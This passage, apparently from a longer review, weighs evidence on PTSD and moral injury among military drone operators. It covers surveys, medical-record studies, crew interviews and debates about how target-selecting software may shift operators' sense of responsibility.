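Wayne Chappelle led much of the US Air Force's research on PTSD in drone crews. Chappelle and McDonald (2012) used a 2010 survey of 670 drone operators and 751 other airmen. Chappelle and colleagues repeated the survey in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014) and found less distress and fewer PTSD symptoms than in 2010. In another 2014 paper, Chappelle's team found that 4.3% of 1,084 operators, or about 47 people, reported a pattern of moderate to severe PTSD symptoms. Journalists quote this figure most often. In a later Air Force survey, 6.2% of operators met the symptom criteria.

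Other researchers have counted diagnoses in medical records. Otto and Webber (2013) used Air Force records from 2003 to 2011, and their work has been updated with records to 2019. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), the largest study of Army crews, covered 678,548 enlisted soldiers, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators at some point between 2012 and 2014.

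A few researchers have interviewed operators instead. Wood and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, combined questionnaires with a structured clinical interview, the best of the three methods for diagnosing PTSD.

| Study | Design | Drone sample | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and McDonald (2012) | Questionnaire, 2010 | 670 US Air Force operators | 751 other airmen | More distress and PTSD symptoms than in the repeat survey |
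| Otto and Webber (2013) | Medical records, 2003–2011 | US Air Force drone pilots | Conventional pilots; other Air Force jobs | Mental health diagnoses about as common as in conventional pilots, and rarer than in other jobs |
| Chappelle et al. (2014) | Questionnaire | 1,084 US Air Force operators | Published rates for returning troops (10–18%) | 4.3% with moderate to severe PTSD symptoms |
| Later US Air Force survey | Questionnaire | US Air Force operators | – | 6.2% met PTSD symptom criteria |
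| Wood and colleagues | Questionnaires and clinical interviews | US Air Force operators | – | No current PTSD caused by remote warfare |
| Gal and colleagues (2016) | Questionnaires | 41 Israeli operators | Standard cutoffs for depression and anxiety | No clinical PTSD |
| *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019) | Questionnaires | British operators | Other British military groups | No probable PTSD; 30% with milder PTSD symptoms |
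| Nelson and colleagues (2022) | Medical and personnel records, 2012–2014 | 2,856 US Army operators | 675,692 other enlisted soldiers | 3.26% diagnosed, against 6.87% of the others; adjusted hazard 34% lower |
| Air Force records to 2019 | Medical records, 2003–2019 | 2,687 drone pilots; 6,793 other drone crew | 840,812 people in other Air Force jobs | PTSD diagnoses less common in drone pilots, 32% more common in other drone crew |

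None of these results supports the idea that most drone operators develop PTSD. The results conflict on whether PTSD is more or less common among operators than among other military personnel. The Army study seems at first to resolve this by showing that it is less common among operators.

The hazard in that study is the rate at which soldiers without a PTSD diagnosis received one. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex, aptitude scores, length of service and time since deployment, Nelson and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.66, which means about 66 new diagnoses among drone operators for every 100 among the same number of similar soldiers in other jobs. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.80, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower rate.

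They also adjusted for the soldiers' scores on a PTSD screening checklist. This is questionable because drone work may change the symptoms the checklist measures, in which case adjusting for the score can hide part of the work's effect. But the adjustment can't be the main reason for the result, since operators had less than half the diagnosis rate of other soldiers even before any adjustment.

A more serious doubt is that operators with symptoms may have avoided the clinic. Only 178 of the 2,856 operators took the checklist, and after adjustment, operators were 35% less likely than other soldiers to be screened. Those who took it scored about as high as other soldiers. These results could also mean that fewer operators became ill and that the few who did had ordinary symptoms. The records don't show which explanation is right, and Nelson and colleagues mention that operators might play down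 their symptoms to keep working.

In their review, Xue and colleagues misreport this study's PTSD incidence within 24 months as 8.2%, whereas the paper gives 3.26%. They also cite the study for differences between operators who carry out strikes and operators who only watch, but Nelson and colleagues did not separate the two groups. This weakens the review's claim that strike crews feel more guilt and shame.

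### Why the results disagree

A questionnaire can find people with PTSD who never see a doctor, but it also flags people who don't have the disorder. If ten of 1,000 operators have PTSD, a questionnaire that correctly identifies eight of them and wrongly flags 4% of the other 990 will produce about 48 positive results. The survey would report a rate of 4.8%, although the true rate is 1%. False positives could therefore explain part of the gap that Military.com's *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes between the 4.3% in Chappelle's survey and the rate of under 1% in military records. They could also explain why Wood and colleagues found no PTSD from remote warfare when they interviewed people, despite higher levels of distress.

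Operators can be unwell without having a diagnosis. The British survey found no probable cases of PTSD, yet 70% of the operators said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, and 41% reported potentially hazardous drinking. The operators were not at higher risk of mental health problems than comparable British military groups. But the survey's measure of impairment is unusual in this field, so it is hard to know whether 70% is high for military personnel.

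The figures also cover different lengths of time. A survey counts people who have symptoms when they fill in the form, while the Army study counted new diagnoses over an average of about two and a half years. The Army study's 3.26% and Chappelle's 4.3% therefore measure different things, even though the numbers are close.

A US Air Force pilot who receives a mental health diagnosis loses flying status until treatment succeeds and the service grants a waiver, which often takes three months to a year. Pilots who fear for their careers therefore have a strong reason not to report symptoms. In records up to 2019, drone pilots had less than half the rate of new mental health and behavioural diagnoses found in other Air Force jobs. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, who work on the same missions, had almost the same rate as other airmen. Pilots also had a higher rate of sleep disorders,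 perhaps because telling a doctor about poor sleep feels safer than mentioning nightmares about a strike.

Pilots must also meet stricter mental and physical standards, so concealment is not the only possible explanation. Still, the records clearly depend on whether people seek help. When the Air Force started its programme for drone crews in 2015, the rate of sleep disorder diagnoses doubled among drone pilots and rose by nearly 170% among conventional pilots. Their sleep is unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so more of them probably reported a problem they already had.

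An anonymous survey reduces operators' fear of being identified but doesn't remove it. Gal and colleagues point out that Israel's drone community is small enough for some participants to worry that others would recognise them. Popular ideas about the job may also discourage operators from asking for help. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, who interviewed 11 people with knowledge of drone pilots' working conditions, were concerned that comparing the work to a video game could increase stigma. An operator who often hears that comparison may expect a psychologist not to take him seriously.

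Armed forces choose drone operators carefully, and people who cope badly may leave before researchers can survey them. In Israel, only a small share of trainees complete the course. The 41 operators in the Israeli survey were also volunteers, and Gal and colleagues suspect that more resilient operators may have been more willing to take part. Relying on volunteers could also bias a survey the other way, if the people with the most to complain about are the most willing to answer.

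The best-known finding of the Israeli survey is that operators with more than three years in the job had a higher average depression score than newer operators (5.69 compared with 2.58). They also reported more stress. Both depression averages were in the normal range. Gal and colleagues ran about 50 comparisons and found four statistically significant differences, where chance alone would produce two or three. An effect of seniority is plausible because the pressure of the job grows with rank in Israel, but a sample of 41 is too small to establish it.

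Norrholm's review concludes that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of conventional aircraft, while Nelson and colleagues found less PTSD in drone operators than in other soldiers. Both could be right, because they compare drone crews with different groups. In the Air Force records, drone pilots had 0.44 times the rate of mental health and behavioural diagnoses found in other Air Force jobs, and conventional pilots had 0.31 times that rate. Otto and Webber found no such gap between drone and conventional pilots in the earlier records, but they had fewer years of data.

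The Army comparison group included infantry soldiers, many of whom had faced gunfire and roadside bombs. Drone operators' lower rate of PTSD therefore doesn't show that watching and killing by video is harmless. The best way to test that would be to compare operators who take part in strikes with operators who fly the same drones on the same shifts but don't take part.

None of the large record studies counted how many strikes each operator had carried out or watched. Many operators in the Army study may have seen very few, since about 42% had never deployed to combat and some Army drones carry no weapons. An overall average can therefore hide a high rate of PTSD among the operators who take part in strikes. For example, if one operator in five took part in strikes and 10% of this group developed PTSD, compared with 2% of the rest, the overall rate would be 3.6%, close to what Nelson and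 colleagues found.

Deployment is also a poor measure of exposure to strikes in the Air Force. A crew in Nevada can kill people in Afghanistan without ever deploying, so its members' records look like those of people who have seen no combat. Some research on analysts has measured exposure more directly. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a study of American intelligence personnel in which those who had seen more graphic events through remote warfare reported more symptoms of traumatic stress. This is consistent with exposure itself causing harm, although people who already have symptoms may remember more of what they saw.

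Given these differences, the Army study is good evidence that drone operators as a group receive fewer PTSD diagnoses than other enlisted soldiers, but weak evidence about the people most relevant here, who repeatedly approve or carry out attacks.

### The studies still missing

The study that Congress ordered in the US defence act for fiscal 2026 could answer some of these questions. It must estimate how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone pilots and analysts. According to Military Times, it will compare them with aircrew who fly conventional combat missions and with troops in non-combat flying roles. Having both groups could help separate the effects of combat from those of flying work in general.

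The law also requires the Pentagon to study shift work, lost sleep, isolation, watching killing remotely, and exposure to civilian casualties or traumatic images. Researchers could test whether strikes add to the harm from a bad schedule if they record these factors for each person, but most of the disagreement will remain if they report only an average for each job. The researchers must also judge whether mental health services for drone pilots are adequate and accessible, which should show whether people use them.

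The results the Pentagon sends to the armed services committees must be unclassified, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The Pentagon does not appear to have released any by early October, about two months before the deadline.

Even a very good American study would be a poor guide to Ukraine. According to Adevărul, Ukrainian uncrewed systems carried out almost 357,000 combat missions in April 2026 alone, but nobody has done a representative study of the country's FPV crews. Their situation differs from a Reaper crew's in almost every way that could affect the results. They are in danger themselves, they may go months without a normal night at home, and some have seen about ten people killed in a day.

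Interviews are the main substitute for now. The Kyiv Independent spoke to six former pilots, and two of them, Dmytro Havinskyi and Serhii, thought the screen made killing easier to bear than it is for the infantry. Six people who agreed to talk to a journalist can't represent the whole force. Peter Lee, a researcher who sat with British Reaper crews, told the newspaper that pilots' trauma can emerge years later. If he is right, even a careful survey of serving crews would miss some of the people the work eventually harms.

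## How killing at a distance can lead to moral injury

A count of PTSD diagnoses could easily miss someone like Jamie, an intelligence coordinator whom Lee interviewed. Jamie had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the British Reaper force hoping to do some good there. In his first strike, his crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives, and several civilians died. The crew had followed the rules and used the best intelligence available. After the strike, they watched for hours as people removed bodies from the wreck. "You never forget," he said. "You never want to forget."

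Jamie was in no danger, so fear for his own life can't explain why the strike stayed with him. A more plausible explanation is that he had taken part in something that violated his beliefs about what he was there to do. Lee offers the case as a possible example of moral injury but doesn't diagnose Jamie.

### How the injury develops

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) proposed the best-known account of how an act that conflicts with a person's deeply held moral beliefs does lasting harm. The act need not be a crime, because even killing that is part of a soldier's job can cause guilt and shame later.

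The person then has to deal with the conflict between the act and the belief. Litz and colleagues think most service members can absorb most of what they do and see in war, because training, rules of engagement, comrades and public acceptance help them make sense of it. The difficulty may begin when they leave the military setting and those explanations become less convincing. A Reaper operator leaves that setting after every shift, whereas a soldier usually stays in it until the end of a deployment.

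Much of the model depends on how the person explains the act. Suppose two crew members take part in a strike that kills a child. One thinks, "The intelligence was wrong that day," which puts the cause outside himself and limits it to one event. The other thinks, "I am someone who kills children," which puts the cause in his own character, which he will carry into every other part of his life. The model predicts more lasting harm for the second man.

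These explanations tend to produce different emotions. Guilt about an act can push a person to apologise or make amends, whereas shame about the whole self makes people want to hide. A man who expects his wife to be disgusted by what he did may stop talking to her about work, then about most other things. His withdrawal cuts him off from the people most likely to offer a kinder explanation, so he goes on condemning himself. The memory keeps returning, and he may harm himself, sabotage his own success or lose hope of being a good person again.

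Litz and colleagues describe an eight-step treatment that interrupts this cycle. It begins with building a trusting relationship with a therapist. Later the patient talks through the event with an imagined moral authority who cares about him. He also looks for ways to make amends and rebuilds ties with other people. He may still think the act was wrong and yet come to believe that he can live a decent life.

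The order of these steps was largely a hypothesis in 2009. Litz and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had studied moral injury systematically and that it was unclear how much of the harm occurred through guilt and shame.

### How it differs from fear

In PTSD caused by danger, reminders of the event continue to set off alarm after the threat has gone. In one common treatment, patients revisit the memory repeatedly in a safe place until it frightens them less. This may do little for an operator who killed a family by mistake, because he already knows he is safe and revisiting the memory won't change what he did.

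Research on American veterans of Vietnam gives some support to the distinction. Those who had taken part in or seen atrocities tended to have more intrusive memories and avoidance, but not more hyperarousal, the constant state of alarm that often follows a threat to life. In a 1997 study that Litz and colleagues describe, guilt about combat accounted for 30% of the variation in intrusive memories and avoidance that other factors didn't explain, but only 8% of such variation in overall PTSD severity.

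PTSD and moral injury overlap. The first American definition of PTSD, from 1980, included guilt about things a person had done to survive, and guilt and shame can still count towards the diagnosis. *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* describes PTSD as a fear response and moral injury as a loss of moral meaning, but says they often occur together. It adds that the current American diagnostic manual has a code for moral, religious or spiritual problems, which lets a clinician record such a problem without calling it a mental disorder.

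### Killing and later symptoms

The psychologist Shira Maguen and her colleagues tested whether killing in combat does harm beyond that of other combat experiences. Among Vietnam veterans, those who had killed reported more PTSD symptoms, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), violent behaviour and difficulty functioning. Among Iraq veterans, killing was associated with PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems. Both results held after her team adjusted for general combat exposure. *An exploration of the viability and usefulness of the construct of moral injury* (Drescher, Foy and colleagues, 2011) describes these killings as allowed by the rules of war.

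In an older comparison, the psychologist Rachel MacNair found that Vietnam veterans who had killed but seen only light combat had more PTSD symptoms than veterans who had seen heavy combat without killing. A Reaper drone crew in Nevada is an extreme version of the first group, because it kills without being in physical danger.

Neither result proves that killing caused the symptoms. Veterans reported their own experiences, often many years later, and a questionnaire about combat can't capture all the danger they faced. If those who killed had also been in more danger than the questionnaire recorded, some of the effect attributed to killing would be due to danger, even after the adjustment. Unlike drone crews, the veterans had also smelled, heard and sometimes touched the dead.

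Killing is also too common in war to be the whole explanation. In a 2003 survey of American soldiers and Marines, 32% said they had been directly responsible for the death of an enemy fighter and 20% for the death of a non-combatant. Most people who kill in war do not seem to develop a lasting injury, so the circumstances of the killing and what it means to them must matter a great deal.

### What drone crews felt after killing

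The largest set of interviews on this question comes from Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown both fighter jets and drones. He interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper pilots and sensor operators from 13 American squadrons, all of whom had killed people by remote control. All but three remembered physical signs of nerves around their first strike, such as shaking hands or a racing heart. One had fired about 1,000 practice shots but was still surprised by how much the real one affected him.

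After the first strike, 82 of the 111 had a significant emotional response. The response was entirely positive for 46, entirely negative for 19 and mixed for 17. People with mixed feelings were typically pleased that the mission had succeeded or that they had helped friendly troops, but sad that they had taken a life. One interviewee felt elated on the day and sad the next, though he never doubted that the people he killed "needed to die".

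Most of the negative reactions were brief. Ten people said theirs lasted more than 48 hours. Seven said it disrupted their work or personal life, and seven, not necessarily the same ones, felt they had never fully recovered. None of the seven who reported disruption had experience in crewed aircraft before they started on drones.

Some kinds of strike upset crews much more often than their first strike did. Campo compared first strikes with attacks in which friendly troops were in danger, and with those that harmed, or nearly harmed, people or property the crew had not meant to hit.

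| Event | Negative emotion | Disrupted work or personal life | Felt unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 52.6% | 15.8% | 10.5% |
| Actual or near collateral damage | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 72.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |

The differences in negative emotion were statistically significant, but those in the last two columns were not. Campo says that crews were 7.2 times more likely to have a negative reaction to unintended casualties than to a first strike. This exaggerates the difference, because 7.2 is an odds ratio. The odds are the share of people who had a negative reaction divided by the share who did not, which is about 2.7 (72.7/27.3) for unintended casualties and about 0.39 (27.9/72.1) for first strikes, giving a ratio of about 7. The share of people who reacted negatively was only 2.6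 times as high for unintended casualties, at 73% compared with 28%.

The sample for these events was probably very small. Campo withheld the numbers for security reasons, but all the percentages for unintended casualties are consistent with 11 cases; for example, eight out of 11 is 72.7%. Crews may also have remembered upsetting strikes more readily than uneventful ones.

In a study published in 2018, Chappelle's team interviewed 74 Predator and Reaper crew members and found a similar pattern. Crew who had seen civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to have a negative reaction (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and those who had seen unintended damage to property were 1.94 times as likely. Age, marital status, previous deployments, number of strikes, familiarity with the target and sharper video had no clear effect.

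Surprisingly, damage to property seemed to upset crews as much as civilian deaths did. The estimates come from only 74 people, so they are too imprecise to show that the effects are equal. Some of the distress might also come from professional failure. Crews take great pride in hitting exactly what they intend to hit, so even a damaged wall can be a sign that they made a mistake.

### Preparation and refusal

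Three-quarters of Campo's interviewees felt psychologically prepared for their first strike. Some credited colleagues' stories or earlier missions on which they had almost fired. Others thought nothing could have prepared them. Former fighter and bomber pilots were the most likely to feel prepared (90%), and one in ten of them reacted badly. Among former transport and reconnaissance pilots, 65% felt prepared and 44% reacted badly. The difference in reactions between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

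Lee noticed a similar tendency among British crews. He suggests this is because people who train on fast jets know for years that they may have to kill, whereas someone who joins a transport squadron may never have expected to. He also met people from non-combat backgrounds who coped very well, so a person's previous aircraft is a poor predictor of how they will react.

Support after a strike seems to matter too. In Campo's study, crew from squadrons that didn't usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely to report a negative reaction to their first strike. This fits the model of Litz and colleagues, in which other people help a person find a bearable explanation. Another possible explanation is that happier squadrons socialise more.

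About 4% of the interviewees, or roughly four people, had opted out of a strike to avoid killing. Half of them tried to hide the reason from their commanders. Lee met two British crew members who could no longer kill, even when the target was legal and correctly identified. One of them, a sensor operator called Jake, had to choose between two men because one weapon couldn't hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live for another sixty years.

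Campo probably missed some of the people most affected by killing, because he interviewed only those still flying. A psychologist at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told him that fewer than ten people, or about 0.2% of aircrew, had left flying duties in four years because of combat-related trauma. The figure suggests few people had visibly broken down, but it doesn't include anyone who left for another stated reason.

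### Closeness and distance

In *On Killing*, the former US Army officer Dave Grossman argued that killing becomes easier as the distance from the victim grows. Bomber crews in the Second World War could tell themselves they weren't trying to kill anyone in particular. Lee thinks Reaper crews have lost much of this protection. Their cameras show the ground about as clearly as a First World War pilot saw an enemy aircraft 100 yards away. One British pilot described keeping the aircraft over the site after a strike while the dead man's wife and children received his body.

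The evidence that this intimacy causes distress is weaker than such stories suggest. None of Campo's interviewees reported forming a personal connection with a target, even after tracking one for a long time. Those who had fired while using high-definition video said it didn't affect them any differently. Chappelle's team found no clear effect of either factor.

These results deserve some weight because they contradict a popular explanation that crews could easily have endorsed. But Campo asked whether they had developed deep personal knowledge of the target or an intimate connection, and many people would find it hard to say yes to an officer of their own service. Someone could also honestly say no and still be upset at the sight of a dead man's children. One interviewee who had killed a man told Campo that he "felt bad for him and his family". The number of crew who had tracked a target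 for a long time is also secret, so it is hard to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

*Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Blair, who flew drones for the US Air Force, and House, who counselled drone crews, say that how well a crew can see a target, and for how long, matters more than physical distance. What the crew learns about the target also matters. Killing him becomes harder if he turns out to be an ordinary man fighting for understandable reasons, but it can be easier to live with if he has tortured hostages or murdered aid workers.

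They draw moral harm as a curve. It is low when a crew knows almost nothing about a target, rises as the crew begins to see him as a person, and falls again if they learn enough to agree that he must die. On this account, the harm is greatest when the crew sees the target as a person but doesn't know why someone wants him dead. An operator who receives a target from software could easily be in that position.

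The curve could explain why Campo found no overall effect of long tracking, since familiarity might make some strikes harder and others easier. But Blair and House drew it from their experience with crews and didn't fit it to any measurements. One of their cases also complicates it. A pilot waited for hours until a notorious terrorist facilitator had walked far enough from his child, then killed him without hurting the child. The child went to the body and tried to put it back together. The pilot had good reason to think the strike was right, and he had carried it out perfectly, but he asked for another crew to take over.

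Information about the target can also be wrong. The watchers who followed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul believed they had a reason to kill him. A crew that comes to terms with a strike because of what its commanders said may feel betrayed as well as guilty if it later learns that the commanders were wrong.

### Civilians, responsibility and leaders

Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) measured moral injury in drone personnel more directly in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, a US Air Force study presented in August 2026. About 375 people on active duty completed questionnaires. Sixteen questions covered how often they had encountered particular kinds of combat event remotely. The researchers grouped these under friendly forces, enemy forces, non-combatants, weapons, violent acts and a sense of responsibility. Other questions covered how well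 their colleagues and leaders supported them.

The researchers measured moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, which has nine questions. They used an overall score and also divided the answers into three parts: witnessing wrongdoing, doing wrong oneself and feeling betrayed.

Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links with moral injury, especially with its witnessing component. Combat exposure was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. People who felt well supported by their leaders reported less betrayal in particular. Leader support also appeared to change the effect of events involving non-combatants, though not always by simply reducing it.

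The findings about non-combatants agree with those of Campo and Chappelle's team, which makes them more credible, but the study can't establish what causes moral injury. Participants answered the questions only once, so existing guilt may have affected how many civilian deaths they remembered or how responsible they felt. The people with the worst experiences may also have left the Air Force, as Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge.

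Some of the questions also come close to measuring the same thing twice. Someone who has watched civilians die is more likely to agree with the scale's statement that they "saw things that were morally wrong". People who feel betrayed by their leaders will probably not describe them as supportive. The link between leader support and betrayal could therefore be strong even if better leadership did nothing to prevent moral injury.

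The number of tests makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers combined 16 exposure questions, two kinds of support and four moral injury scores, which gave 128 analyses. Each analysis tested the effect of exposure, the effect of support, and whether support changed the effect of exposure, for a total of 384 tests. About 19 of these would be statistically significant by chance if none of the variables were related.

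Colon Rivera and colleagues allow for false positives by comparing the share of significant results with the 5% expected by chance. For example, if 12 of 24 tests involving friendly forces were significant, that would be ten times the expected rate. But those 24 tests come from only three questions. The researchers tested each question once with colleagues' support and again with leaders' support, using the same people. The overall moral injury score also includes the answers that make up the other three scores. A single chance result could therefore appear several times.

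This is a bigger problem for the buffering results than for the main ones. The effects of support on the link between exposure and moral injury were weaker, and were significant only two to three times as often as chance would predict. A few false positives, each counted several times, might explain that. Better leadership is worth having anyway, but this study is only weak evidence that it protects people after a strike that kills civilians.

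### Pride, pleasure and feeling nothing

Many people who have killed by drone say it didn't hurt them. Ken, a former member of a British Reaper squadron, told Lee that he missed the thrill of planning a successful attack. His wife agreed that the work had hardly affected him. Another experienced crew member said he felt "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target. Such people were rare among the 66 current and former personnel Lee interviewed. Most of the others described effects they could live with.

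American crews often took pleasure in having protected someone. Four of Campo's 111 interviewees felt euphoric for more than a day after a strike, and all four linked this to completing the mission or removing a threat to friendly troops. Only one interviewee said he wished he could shoot more. The protective role can also cause distress. A British pilot called Johnny was watching over a ground patrol when a bomb hidden under a puddle blew up one of its vehicles, and he told Lee that the feeling of impotence had stayed with him.

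Ross, the British intelligence coordinator who saw a US Marine die, said that strikes he couldn't carry out were harder on him than those he could. When civilians were too close, the crew had to leave an armed enemy free to kill someone else. So holding fire can also be a potentially morally injurious event, even when it is clearly right.

Ukrainian pilots who spoke to reporters in 2026 expressed much less sympathy for the people they killed. Mariia, who flew drones under the call sign Vozhata, told The Kyiv Independent that killing Russian soldiers was "a joy". She compared it to scoring points in a game, but also described the excitement as a form of psychological protection. Yevhenia, a 22-year-old operator who joined the army after a childhood friend died in the war, told Ward she had "no emotions toward these people". She said the hardest part of her work was keeping her own side's soldiers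 safe.

Litz and colleagues' model can explain this without assuming that the pilots are hiding an injury. Killing an invader may not violate their moral beliefs, so the first step in the model may never happen. Blair and House would probably say that these pilots agree with the reason for the strike. They are defending their own homes, which is a more immediate reason than most Reaper crews have.

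Other pilots' accounts are harder to interpret. Yehor, a former drone company commander, said his first confirmed kills felt "better than a birthday or Christmas". Later he felt nothing, even when an explosion threw part of a man's body about 50 metres into the air. His best friend had died beside him, and he said his ability to see Russian soldiers as human had fallen "to zero". He may have got used to the work. But Blair and House believe that long exposure to killing can wear away people's ability to connect with others, and consider this the most dangerous stage in the long run.

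Lee warns that trauma can appear years later, and this may prove true of some of these pilots. But treating distress as proof of injury and calm as proof of delayed injury would be a mistake, because no testimony could then contradict the theory. Researchers need to follow the same people for years to find out how often calm lasts.

The testimony is also selective on both sides. Clinicians developed much of the research on moral injury while trying to understand why war trauma is so damaging (Litz, 2019, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Moral Injury*), and they saw more people who were suffering than people who felt fine. A Ukrainian soldier who speaks to a reporter during the war has good reasons not to express pity for the enemy.

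Stigma may keep others silent. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2025) report in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* that their 11 respondents, from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel, thought drone pilots' distance from the battlefield made stigma more likely, though this varied between countries and units. Their responses suggest why pilots might hide distress, but 11 respondents are too few to estimate how many do.

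### Is it really an injury?

Many moral injury scales mainly measure whether a troubling event happened, not whether it did lasting harm. The Air Force study has this problem because it used the Moral Injury Events Scale, which was designed to measure exposure to events. Some of the scale's questions also measure whether the person feels troubled, so a high score can mean that someone saw terrible things, still suffers from them, or both. *Moral injury* (2019), a review, could not combine results across studies because they measured events and injuries so differently. Estimates of how many soldiers develop feelings of shame, guilt, betrayal or anger after deployment range from about 5% to 25%, according to *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury*.

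A newer questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, separates the two. Its first part asks whether people did, failed to do or saw something that violated their values. Only those who say yes answer the 18 questions in the second part, about how the event has affected them in the past month. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a total of 27 or more out of 72 indicates probable moral injury. Earlier research with the scale found that 49.3% of US veterans had experienced such an event, while 6.5% of combat veterans had probable moral injury.

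In *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025) used this scale to survey 1,232 combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders. After adjusting for PTSD and depression, they found that people above the cutoff had 3.4 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts and 6.2 times the odds of ever having attempted suicide. This is good evidence that a high score identifies people with a serious problem that a PTSD questionnaire could miss. It is less clear that moral injury caused the suicide attempts, since some may have happened before the morally injurious event. Only about 6% of the sample scored above the cutoff, so the strength of the association is also uncertain.

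A more philosophical objection is that distress after killing may be healthy. We would probably think less of someone who killed a child by accident and felt fine the next morning. Dmytro Havinskyi, the pilot who dropped a second grenade on a wounded Russian, told The Kyiv Independent that people who want to remain human shouldn't take pleasure in killing. His unease may also have been justified. Nadia Volkova, a Ukrainian lawyer, told the newspaper that a blanket order to finish off the wounded would probably break international law.

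Litz and colleagues knew of this problem and said they didn't want to turn moral distress into an illness. The usual reply is to reserve the word "injury" for distress that lasts and interferes with a person's life. Someone who can no longer face his children after a strike might qualify, but someone who grieves for a week and still thinks about it occasionally would not. Campo similarly separated the 36 people who reacted badly to their first strike from the seven whose reaction disrupted their lives.

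That seems a sensible rule for deciding who needs treatment, but it doesn't settle whether someone has responded well morally. Jake, who had struggled to choose between two men, told Lee that he hated having killed people and also hated "the fact that I seem to be able to live with it". A clinician might see his adjustment as a recovery, but Jake seems to have experienced it partly as a loss.

Armed forces also have a practical reason not to treat every doubt as a symptom. Some people who opted out of strikes hid their reasons, perhaps because they expected their commanders to see reluctance as weakness. A service that screens out or trains away that reluctance may have fewer distressed operators, but it may also lose some of the people most likely to stop an attack that should not go ahead.

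## What changes when software selects the target

Jake, the British sensor operator, struggled with choosing which of two men would die. A weapon that selected its own targets would have made that choice for him, and he might only have had to approve it or let it go ahead. Some researchers expect this to protect operators, while others expect it to leave them answerable for deaths they could do little to prevent, which might be harder to live with than a choice of their own.

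### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, warned that the design of weapon controls could create a "moral buffer". A screen that shows people as symbols and recommends what to do about them distances users from the results of their actions. Users may start to treat the computer as the one that decides. Cummings thought this was dangerous because people who feel less responsible for a weapon may use it with less thought.

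Other writers see the same buffer as a benefit. The philosopher Erich Riesen argued in 2022 that autonomous weapons would reduce the psychological and moral risks to soldiers, and that this gives armies a strong reason to use them if the weapons can reliably follow the laws of war. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of ethical research on drone swarms, describes this position as a duty to shield operators from guilt, trauma and moral failure. In terms of Litz and colleagues' model of moral injury, autonomous weapons would protect an operator by letting him blame a wrongful death on the software instead of his own character.

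Some people seem to use software to ease their conscience. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, an experiment about sharing money, participants who involved an AI in the decision gave significantly less to the other person. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have planned to give less anyway.

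The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicted the opposite. In 2019 she argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. For example, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road, but it is hard for anyone to keep watching a car that nearly always drives itself safely.

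An operator supervising an autonomous weapon might have ten seconds to stop each attack and know nothing about the target except the software's label. If one attack kills a family, her commanders can say that a human was in charge. She may feel guilty because she didn't stop it, helpless because she had no way to recognise the mistake, and betrayed by the people who gave her the job.

Longo finds this prediction more convincing than the first. Drawing on work by Molendijk and colleagues, he warns that operators with large amounts of data may overestimate their control, then feel powerless when a sensor fails. They may feel remorse even if nobody broke a rule, or lose trust in their organisation if they doubt the criteria built into the software. His main evidence against a shielding effect is that distance has not reliably protected drone crews from distress. But people usually chose those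 crews' targets, so the crews' distress is only indirect evidence about what happens when software chooses them.

### Killing on someone else's instructions

The psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have studied what happens to the sense of agency, the experience of having caused an outcome oneself, when another person makes the choice. People tend to take credit for good results and deny responsibility for bad ones, so the researchers don't rely only on asking them. They also use an effect called intentional binding. When people press a key deliberately and hear a tone a moment later, they judge the delay to be shorter than when something else moves their finger. The researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

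In a 2016 experiment, volunteers could earn money by giving another volunteer a painful electric shock. They estimated the delay between their action and its result at 367 milliseconds on average when they chose freely, and at 426 milliseconds when the experimenter told them what to do. The longer estimates suggest that obeying an order made the result feel less like their own doing.

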